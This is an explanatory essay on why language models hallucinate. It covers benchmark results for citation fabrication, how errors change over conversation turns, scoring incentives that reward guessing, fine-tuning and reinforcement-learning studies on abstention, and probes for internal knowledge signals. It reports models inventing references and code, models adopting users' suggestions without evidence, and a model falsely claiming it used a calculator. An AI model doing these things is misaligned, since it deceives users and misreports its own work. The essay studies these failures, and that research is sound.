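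A second language model plays the user. After each of the model's first two replies, it reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three replies. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

For questions in law, research and medicine, a language model extracts the claims in each reply that come with a reference. A judge model then searches the web and reads the full text of the sources it finds, including PDFs. It checks whether the reference is real and correct, and whether the source supports the whole claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of extracted claims that fail. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled five claims per reply.

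Coding replies rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for packages, functions and function arguments that don't exist. The rate for coding is the share of replies that contain at least one of these.

These rules are strict. One claim in the paper describes SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but SimpleQA was designed to have answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails. A legal citation with the wrong year also fails, as does a true claim that its cited source only partly supports. The rates therefore include careless sourcing as well as invention.

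To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from research replies. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97% of references and 88% of content, while the students matched each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. Even if all the judge's content errors were too harsh, correcting for them would still leave a measured rate of 84% above 70%.

### Rates with and without search

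The researchers tested 17 configurations of models released between August and December 2025. These are some of the results.

| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
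| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average and GPT-5 nano the highest. The averages combine three rates per claim with one rate per reply, so Opus 4.5's 60% average is not exactly the share of its claims that were fabricated. For law, research and medicine alone, Opus 4.5 averaged 71.5% without search and 30.6% with it.

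Search helped most in research and medicine. With search, Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% in coding and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% in law, though both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Search halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in coding, so its effect depends on the model as well as the task.

In the research results, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. These categories overlap because a claim with a false reference usually fails the content check too. Subtracting the false references from all the failed claims gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport it.

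| Model, on research questions | False reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |

With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking nearly stopped citing false references, but almost half of its claims still cited a real source that didn't support them. The models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they could find a paper but not read it. GPT models cited research papers more often, while Claude models cited encyclopedic sources more often, which the researchers think probably explains why Claude's content improved more. If so, part of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from choosing sources it could read.

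A model without a search tool faces a similar problem with its training data. The researchers suggest that a paper's title appears on many web pages, while the details of its findings often appear only in the paper itself. A model can therefore learn the title well enough to cite it without learning what the paper found.

### Citations, obscure subjects and length

Much of the fabrication in these conversations appears in the model's first reply, which is an ordinary answer to a single question. Opus 4.5's first replies to the research questions contained 256 wrong references.

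The demand for citations is a more likely cause. Without it, a judge would check whether each claim is true rather than whether one particular document supports it. In Naboulsi's single-question experiment, asking for citations raised fabrication much more than asking for a longer answer did. HalluHard asked for citations in every turn, so its results can't show how much of the rate comes from this demand.

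On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects, models in the GPT-5 family can have hallucination rates of around 1% without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 47% in law and 87% in research. The gap gives some idea of the combined effect of HalluHard's conditions, but conversation is only one of them. HalluHard also has harder subjects, requires citations and uses a stricter judge.

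Some of the difference comes from how obscure the subject is. Most models fabricated less in Python, a widely used programming language, than in Scala or Elixir. GPT-5's fabrication rate was 29% in Python, 63% in Scala and 62% in Elixir.

But obscure papers can't account for all of the failures in research. Half of the research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations. Suppose the two halves contributed equally to the sample and every claim in the obscure half failed. For Opus 4.5's overall rate to be 84%, the rate *r* in the well-known half would still have to be:

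$$\frac{100\%+r}{2}=84\%\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=68\%$$

This shows that choosing well-known topics isn't enough to make cited answers reliable. Obscurity could still be a cause, because a question based on a famous paper can lead a model to cite an obscure one.

To study obscurity without requiring long answers, the researchers wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for invented ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and they asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which doesn't exist.

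Models fabricated more answers about obscure real items than about invented ones, where they declined more often. The researchers suggest that obscure items, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. This explanation can't hold for every invented item, though, since models often accepted the recombined species names devised by Bang and colleagues and the fictional JavaScript packages in *Refusing the Impossible*.

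Models also declined far more often in this experiment than in their long answers. A model can leave a missing fact out of a long answer, but a short answer contains little else. HalluHard's scoring also doesn't reward a model for pointing out the gap. The tool that extracts claims from legal answers skips expressions of uncertainty, so admitting ignorance lowers the rate only if it replaces a claim that would have failed.

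GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more of the short questions when it reasoned step by step first, especially those about obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline fewer.

Length seems to matter less than citations or obscurity. In law, research and medicine, the rate is a share of claims, so a longer reply doesn't automatically score worse. In the law results, more reasoning didn't come with a higher rate, although the researchers warn that it produces longer answers with more references and so more chances for error. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references with no reasoning and 920 at its highest reasoning setting, while its rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. Between its lowest and highest settings, Opus 4.5 went from 734 references to 1,073, and its rate barely changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%.

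### Why later replies get worse in law and better in code

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The researchers attribute this to models conditioning on their own mistakes, so that an error in an earlier reply makes further errors more likely. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first reply to a research question reappeared later.

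| Model | Wrong references in first replies | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 331 | 21 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 4% |

Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) reappeared in later replies. These repetitions are still errors, and a user who sees the same source twice may trust it more. But since so few reappeared, most of the errors in later replies must have been new.

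The count also covers only wrong references. A follow-up question stays on the same subject, so a model would probably cite some of the same sources again, whether they were right or wrong. If models repeated correct references more often than wrong ones, the repetition would be a sign of consistency rather than of errors spreading.

Earlier mistakes could still lead to new ones indirectly, for example if a reply full of doubtful citations led the model to continue in the same style. Evidence from single answers counts against this. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues planted a false first sentence in GPT-4o's biographies, the rest of the text was no less accurate. A conversation might be different, because the user can follow up by asking the model to explain or defend the false claim.

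The later questions may also have been harder. In the legal conversations, the researchers told the simulated user to be "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". A first question about whether testimony is admissible could lead to a request for a precedent on one narrow exception, which the model is less likely to know. The rate would then rise even if the model had made no mistakes in its first reply.

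In coding, the fabrication rate fell from turn to turn. The researchers found that conversations usually began with a broad request to build something, then moved on to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A narrower problem leaves less room for inventing code. By the second turn, the code to be fixed is also in the conversation, so the model can work from it.

The way the researchers count errors adds to this effect, because a single invented function makes the whole reply fail. Suppose each function call has a 3% chance of being invented. A program with 20 calls would fail 46% of the time, and a correction with five calls would fail 14% of the time:

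$$1-0.97^{20}\approx 0.46,\qquad 1-0.97^{5}\approx 0.14$$

The fabrication rate rises with turn number in three subjects and falls in the fourth, so turn number alone can't explain the change. The content of the follow-up question seems to matter more. A narrower question about code needs less new material, while a narrower question about law may need a more obscure source. Asking the same question first in some conversations and third in others would separate the effect of turn number from the effect of content.

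### The same question over several turns

*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) compares long answers to factual questions in single-turn and multi-turn settings. It measures how many tokens a model writes for each correct fact and for each fact that contradicts the reference material. In the multi-turn setting, 12 of 13 models wrote more tokens per correct fact, and the increase was statistically significant for 11. Ten models also wrote significantly more tokens per contradicted fact.

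Conversation therefore made answers use more words per fact, but it also reduced the number of contradictions relative to length. Each answer could still have contained as many contradictions, or more, if the answers were longer. The measure also counts only statements that contradict the reference, so it would miss an invented detail that the reference doesn't mention. HalluHard's judge would reject such a detail, which may be one reason why HalluHard points to more fabrication in later turns while this measure points to fewer errors relative to length.

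A user can also push the model towards a wrong answer, which neither benchmark's main comparison tests. A false assumption in a single prompt can lower accuracy, and a conversation gives the user more chances to introduce one. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks, splitting the possible answers to each question across several turns instead of presenting them together. Accuracy fell, and the models abstained less often when faced with incorrect suggestions, with drops of up to 30% on average and as much as 65% in some models.

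This comparison changes much less than the others. The medical subject matter stays the same, so obscurity can't explain the drop. But some of the drop may come from missing information rather than pressure, because a model that sees one possible answer at a time can't compare it with later ones.

Guo and colleagues also describe "blind switching", in which a model first abstains and then adopts an answer that the user suggests. Models did this at nearly the same rate for correct and incorrect suggestions, in some cases up to 50% of the time. A model that could distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones should have accepted the correct ones much more often.

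Suppose a share *p* of a user's suggestions are correct, and the model adopts any suggestion with probability *s*, whether it is right or wrong. The chance that an adopted answer is correct is then:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{adopted})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)s}=p$$

The model's agreement adds no evidence that a guess is correct. If a patient's guesses are right 30% of the time, the guesses that the model accepts will also be right 30% of the time, but the patient may now believe that the model has confirmed them. By the definition used here, the model has fabricated even if it didn't invent the diagnosis, because it has stated as fact something that it had just declined to say and has no new evidence for.

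User pressure can also combine with other causes. *MM-Snowball* (2026) uses six-turn conversations with an automated attacker to test models that interpret images. The first turn covers basics, such as what an object is or how many there are, and the second covers finer details and objects' positions. The design deliberately draws the model's attention away from the image and towards the growing conversation. A fall in accuracy over the six turns could therefore come from harder questions, a longer history or the attacker's misleading statements.

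The best evidence that conversation itself does harm is the experiment with medical answers, where the user's suggestions changed what models asserted. The high rates in HalluHard stem more from its questions, which require a precise source for every claim, often on a subject about which the model has only general information.

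## Does training reward guessing in some tasks more than in others?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because their training and testing reward it. This might explain why GPT-5 almost always answered factual questions from memory but rarely answered questions about missing charts, a difference that grounding can't explain. They made the argument in September 2025 and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In their account, pretraining produces false statements, and grading gives developers little reason to remove them.

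### Why pretraining produces false statements

Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a judge. A pretrained model gives every statement some probability of being written, and the judge accepts a statement if that probability is above a cutoff. Its test is an equal mix of true statements from the training text and random false ones. Let *V* be the set of valid statements, *E* the set of plausible false ones, err the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>IIV</sub> the share of the test that the judge gets wrong (IIV stands for "is it valid"). With a cutoff of 1/|*E*|:

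$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

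The factor of 2 comes from the test's equal mix of true and false statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but it makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. If the judge rejects true statements, a calibrated model still gives their share of the probability to the statements below the cutoff. Most of those are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

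Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that always names a date, with no information to favor any of them, gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

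The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how common such gaps are. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

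This part of the argument implies that fabrication rates should differ between tasks even if training doesn't reward guessing. A biography of a minor figure needs many facts that appeared once or never in the training data, while a summary takes its facts from the prompt. So even a model that has only been pretrained should fabricate more in biographies, for much the same reason as in the grounding explanation.

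The count of one-off facts fails to predict invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Authors publicize their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several web pages, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, perhaps correctly, that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database is.

Kalai and colleagues disagree with critics who take results like these to mean that hallucination is inevitable, because the bound applies only to calibrated models. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour, so they need a separate explanation for why models still fabricate afterwards.

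### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points, and declining earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average:

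$$p-(1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold and declining otherwise.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Average score of a guess that is 30% likely to be right | Average score of one that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
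| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

They also examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes its tests. Nine of them score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Yet OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

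Results on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA show more clearly how much this matters in practice. Kalai and colleagues tested six models on these questions without telling the models how they would be scored. The shares of wrong and declined answers for the first four models can be calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
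| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | −56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | −5 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5 mini on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5 mini scores far higher, and Claude Opus 4.5 moves from fourth place to second.

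To reduce wrong answers, the researchers then had the four larger models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. A company that chose between versions by accuracy would reject this change, even though it removed two thirds of Gemini's errors.

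### What should happen in each task?

The pressure to guess depends on the model's alternatives and how a grader would score them. That pressure should be strongest on short questions, because declining gives up the only point available. On SimpleQA, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 fit this pattern, each declining 7% of the questions or fewer. But GPT-5 mini declined 63%, though it came from the same company as o4-mini and faced the same popular benchmarks. Those benchmarks alone can't have determined how either model behaves, so other training choices must matter a great deal.

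A model can leave uncertain claims out of a summary. If the grader checks each claim against the article, an unsupported addition can only lose points, so the model has little incentive to guess. Most of the errors that Ravichander and colleagues found in summaries were misreadings rather than additions. This is weak support for the incentive argument, because a model with the article in its prompt has fewer gaps to fill regardless of incentives. The argument also doesn't explain why GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so much worse on Vectara's new articles than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Perhaps habits from other tasks carry over into summaries, or perhaps the larger models draw more inferences from what they read.

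Long answers pose a different problem, because graders often reward detail. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks to give partial credit for admitting ignorance, uses a judge model to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and "I don't know" would probably score the same. A reply with factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information gets 5 or 6. A made-up answer could therefore score higher than an honest refusal even when the judge spots the fabrication.

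The same scale does little to reward a model for leaving gaps in a biography. A biography that omits a dissertation title and one that invents it can fall in the same 5–6 band, and the one with the invented title scores higher if the judge doesn't notice the invention. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that judge models sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

A judge that misses errors can cancel out a harsh penalty. Suppose it gives one point for each detail that looks right, subtracts three for each false detail it notices, and notices a share *d* of the false ones. A detail with a 30% chance of being true then earns:

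$$0.3+0.7(1-d)-3\cdot0.7d=1-2.8d$$

With a perfect judge (*d* = 1), this is the −1.8 from the table. If the judge notices only one false detail in five, the guess scores 0.44, and guessing is rewarded until the judge notices more than about 36% of false details. Improving the fact-checking may therefore reduce fabrication in biographies more than raising the penalty would. However, this is only arithmetic, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model on WildBench scores to measure whether its biographies got worse.

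Software tests grade code more strictly, because a program fails them if it imports a package that doesn't exist. A model that learns from such tests gets no reward for inventing packages, which may help explain why models rarely invent them in response to ordinary requests. But if every training problem has a solution, the model also gets no reward for saying that a problem has none. That would fit the results of *Refusing the Impossible*, where models sometimes warned that a request might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway.

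### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

A benchmark score is not a training reward, which leaves a gap in the argument. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores throughout their work to choose data, methods and models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also blames reward models, the programs that score a model's attempts during post-training. Experiments that retrain a model and measure the change are better evidence than either claim.

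Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, does not reward guessing, because the model only imitates example answers. But the examples can contain facts the model never learned, and it then practises stating things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, an older Google model.

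They asked the model each question 170 times, with different example questions in the prompt and different amounts of randomness. If it never gave the right answer, they called the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. Accuracy closely followed this line:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\cdot\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\cdot\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

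Here |*D*| is the number of training examples, and each *N* is the number of examples of that kind the model has learned to answer correctly. Learning known facts made the model better at using what it already knew, and learning unknown facts did about as much harm as the known facts did good. The model learned unknown facts more slowly, so most of the harm came late in training. With an even mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy peaked at 43.0% and then fell to 38.8% as the model learned the remaining examples.

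The model also became worse at facts it had known well. After long training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had always got right before, compared with 96% if the researchers stopped training early. Accuracy fell even on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model less accurate about who founded a company.

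Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the late decline. The retrained model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so out of every 100 questions it got about 36 right and 22 wrong and declined 41. Without the replacement, the model got 43 right and 57 wrong. A benchmark that counted only right answers would give the model a higher score without the replacement.

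The results suggest why models might fabricate more in some tasks than in others, although the experiment covered only short questions. An example summary takes its facts from the prompt, so imitating it would teach the model to copy. When a person writes an example biography, they may include dozens of facts that the model never learned, and imitating those would teach the model to invent. Gekhman and colleagues caution that their remedies still need testing on long answers, where it is much harder to tell which facts are new to a model.

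A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), describes evidence that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to use the words of the answer even in unrelated contexts. Developers have also changed their methods. Meta, for example, chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to match what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Rewarding only right answers

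Reinforcement learning tests incentives more directly, because the researchers set the reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. They then gave the models problems that had no answer because information was missing or contradictory. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

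After training, the models refused unanswerable word problems much less often. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct went from refusing 30% of them to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, erases one and reports the average of the rest, but the problem no longer gives the starting number. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

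This is close to what Kalai and colleagues predict, except that all the training problems had answers, so "I don't know" was never correct. The drop in refusals could come from the scoring rule, the choice of problems or both.

Shi and colleagues then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those. The refusal rate on unanswerable word problems rose to between 79% and 85% for three of the four models. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, reached only 4% and needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn to refuse. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell only slightly, from 90% to 85% for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. With larger shares of unanswerable problems, some models lost more accuracy.

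The new reward still doesn't teach a model to admit that a problem is too hard for it. Suppose the model thinks a problem has a probability *s* of being unanswerable, and a probability *q* of being solved by the model if it is answerable. "I don't know" earns *s* on average, and an answer earns (1 − *s*)*q*. If the problem clearly has an answer, *s* is 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward however small *q* is. The model therefore learns to spot defective questions. The reward gives it little reason to learn the limits of its own knowledge, although Shi and colleagues say that it does learn them.

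After the same training, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% before the training mixture changed. The set contained no answerable questions, so the result doesn't show whether the model also stopped answering factual questions it could have got right.

### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Other kinds of training can push in the opposite direction. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, all now old, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. A typical question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The main score is the share of these questions on which a model withheld a definite answer.

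They followed one model, Tülu 3, through its post-training, starting from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B:

- **Imitating example answers** made abstention more common for most kinds of question but much less common when the context lacked a necessary detail. The researchers think the example answers included few cases like that.
- **Learning from preferences**, in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one, generally increased abstention further.
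- **Reinforcement learning on checkable answers**, such as solutions to maths problems, reduced it.

The same training can therefore make a model more willing to admit ignorance on one kind of question and less willing on another. The second stage is also evidence against the simple explanation that people's preference for long, detailed answers makes models less honest. However, *AbstentionBench* counts caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a preference for longer replies might raise the score by encouraging caveats.

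The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate still, but its abstention rate stayed the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Both models had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning rather than through rewards, so they may have copied a habit that the other model acquired from its rewards.

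The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but didn't report this. One would expect this if training rewarded the final answer and gave no credit for the doubt.

The drop isn't universal. Kirichenko and colleagues had mixed results when they varied how long OpenAI's o1 reasoned, and their judge was a small model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. In *HalluHard*, the newer GPT-5.2 declined more short questions when it reasoned first. Reasoning can help a model detect gaps in its knowledge, but whether it then declines to answer seems to depend on its training.

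### Can incentives explain the effect of wording?

In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott responds to OpenAI's summary of the explanation with "I don't buy it."

Fabrication rates change with the wording of a request, even within one task. In *Refusing the Impossible*, for example, they were higher for requests for internal documentation than for learners' questions. Both kinds of request ask for code, and the models had finished training before they saw either, so a reward for writing code can't by itself explain the difference.

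A possible reply is that models learn when guessing is rewarded and infer from a prompt's wording whether they are in that situation. Kalai and colleagues say that today's models are always in exam mode. They tested what happens when the prompt states the rules. When GPT-5 mini was told to make its best guess on the same SimpleQA questions, the share it declined fell from 63% to 1.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%. Its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right, and most of its earlier refusals had been well judged.

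GPT-5 mini therefore didn't answer as if taking an exam until the prompt told it to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 was also holding back some guesses, since its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% with the same instruction. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the instruction changed accuracy by at most a point, because they were already answering nearly everything.

If a sentence about scoring can change behaviour this much, subtler wording might have a similar but smaller effect. A request for documentation may resemble training tasks that called for finished code, while a learner's question may resemble ones that called for an explanation. But nobody has shown this, and the idea is hard to disprove because one could invent a training history to explain almost any effect of wording. To test it, researchers would need to train copies of a model with different rewards for different styles of request and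 see whether the fabrication rates change accordingly.

Naboulsi's citation experiment comes closest to answering this question. Asking for references raised fabrication much more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones, which suggests that post-training creates much of the effect. The experiment doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible.

Other effects of wording have little to do with rewards. Models accepted fictional JavaScript packages far more often than misspelled real ones, probably because they didn't notice anything wrong with the fictional names and so had no reason to decline.

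The same limit applies to stated penalties. Kalai and colleagues told the four larger models the penalty for an error, and in nearly every case the models declined more often as the penalty rose. When the penalty was three or nine points, though, all four still had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. Either they overestimated their chances of being right, or they judged them correctly and answered anyway. Users also rarely state a penalty, as the researchers acknowledge, so in ordinary use a model has to judge how serious a mistake would be.

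## Does a model detect its own ignorance equally well in every task?

To decline only when it should, a model needs some internal signal that separates what it knows from what it doesn't. If the same signal works across quiz questions, biographies and code, training the model to say "I don't know" in one of these tasks might make it honest in all of them. If each task has its own signal, learning to decline quiz questions may do little to stop the model from fabricating details in a biography.

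### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes one such signal, based on tracing the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model. By default, the model declines to answer. When a question contains a name it recognizes, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) become active and suppress the refusal. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model responds that it doesn't know.

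This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. For example, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't have the answer. This may also be why three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

Ferrando and colleagues found matching features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. By changing how active these features were, they could make the model refuse questions about things it knew or invent details about things it didn't. They found the features in the pretrained version, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have attached refusals to an existing signal, which developers would hope to do for every task.

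The signal tracks familiarity rather than accuracy. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that builds on this work, Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and interventions on the features also work on that false answer.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from short questions about named people and things. The mechanism fits HalluHard's finding that models fabricate more about obscure real items than about invented ones. It explains less about fabrication in a biography, where the name is familiar throughout and the doubt concerns individual details. Some fabrications involve no name, as when Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku work out the cosine of 23,423 and the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation, although their method can miss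 some.

### Testing a signal on another task

Researchers can look for a more general signal with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. At each layer, or stage of processing, a model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. The researchers record *h* for many true and false statements, or for the model's own right and wrong answers. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

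$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

is near 1 for the true cases and near 0 for the false ones. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *w* defines a "truth direction".

Researchers check whether two tasks share a signal by training a probe on one and testing it on the other. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0. These experiments are only indirect evidence about ignorance, because a model can also answer wrongly by misreading the question or making an arithmetic mistake.

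*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets and found that a probe trained on one generally failed on the others. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues used probes on three small models to predict whether each model's answers were right. The probes carried over among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to biology questions or maths problems.

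Training on six of their seven datasets didn't produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. On average, such a probe approved 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, the chance that an approved answer is right is then:

$$\frac{0.52}{0.52+0.34}\approx 60\%$$

That is only slightly better than the 50% a user would get without the probe. The strictest method tested approved just 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

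*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports large drops in detector performance even between question-answering datasets with a similar structure. By contrast, *CrossHallu* (2026) found that probes for question answering carried over between English and Arabic in some of its six models, and worked well in two models even when both the language and the subject changed.

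Larger models may also have a more consistent signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on ordinary statements also worked on negated ones. They failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the failures above come from small models, so they may make the problem look worse than it is in current models.

### One shared signal or several combined?

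*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a shared signal. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes generalized well across five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgments.

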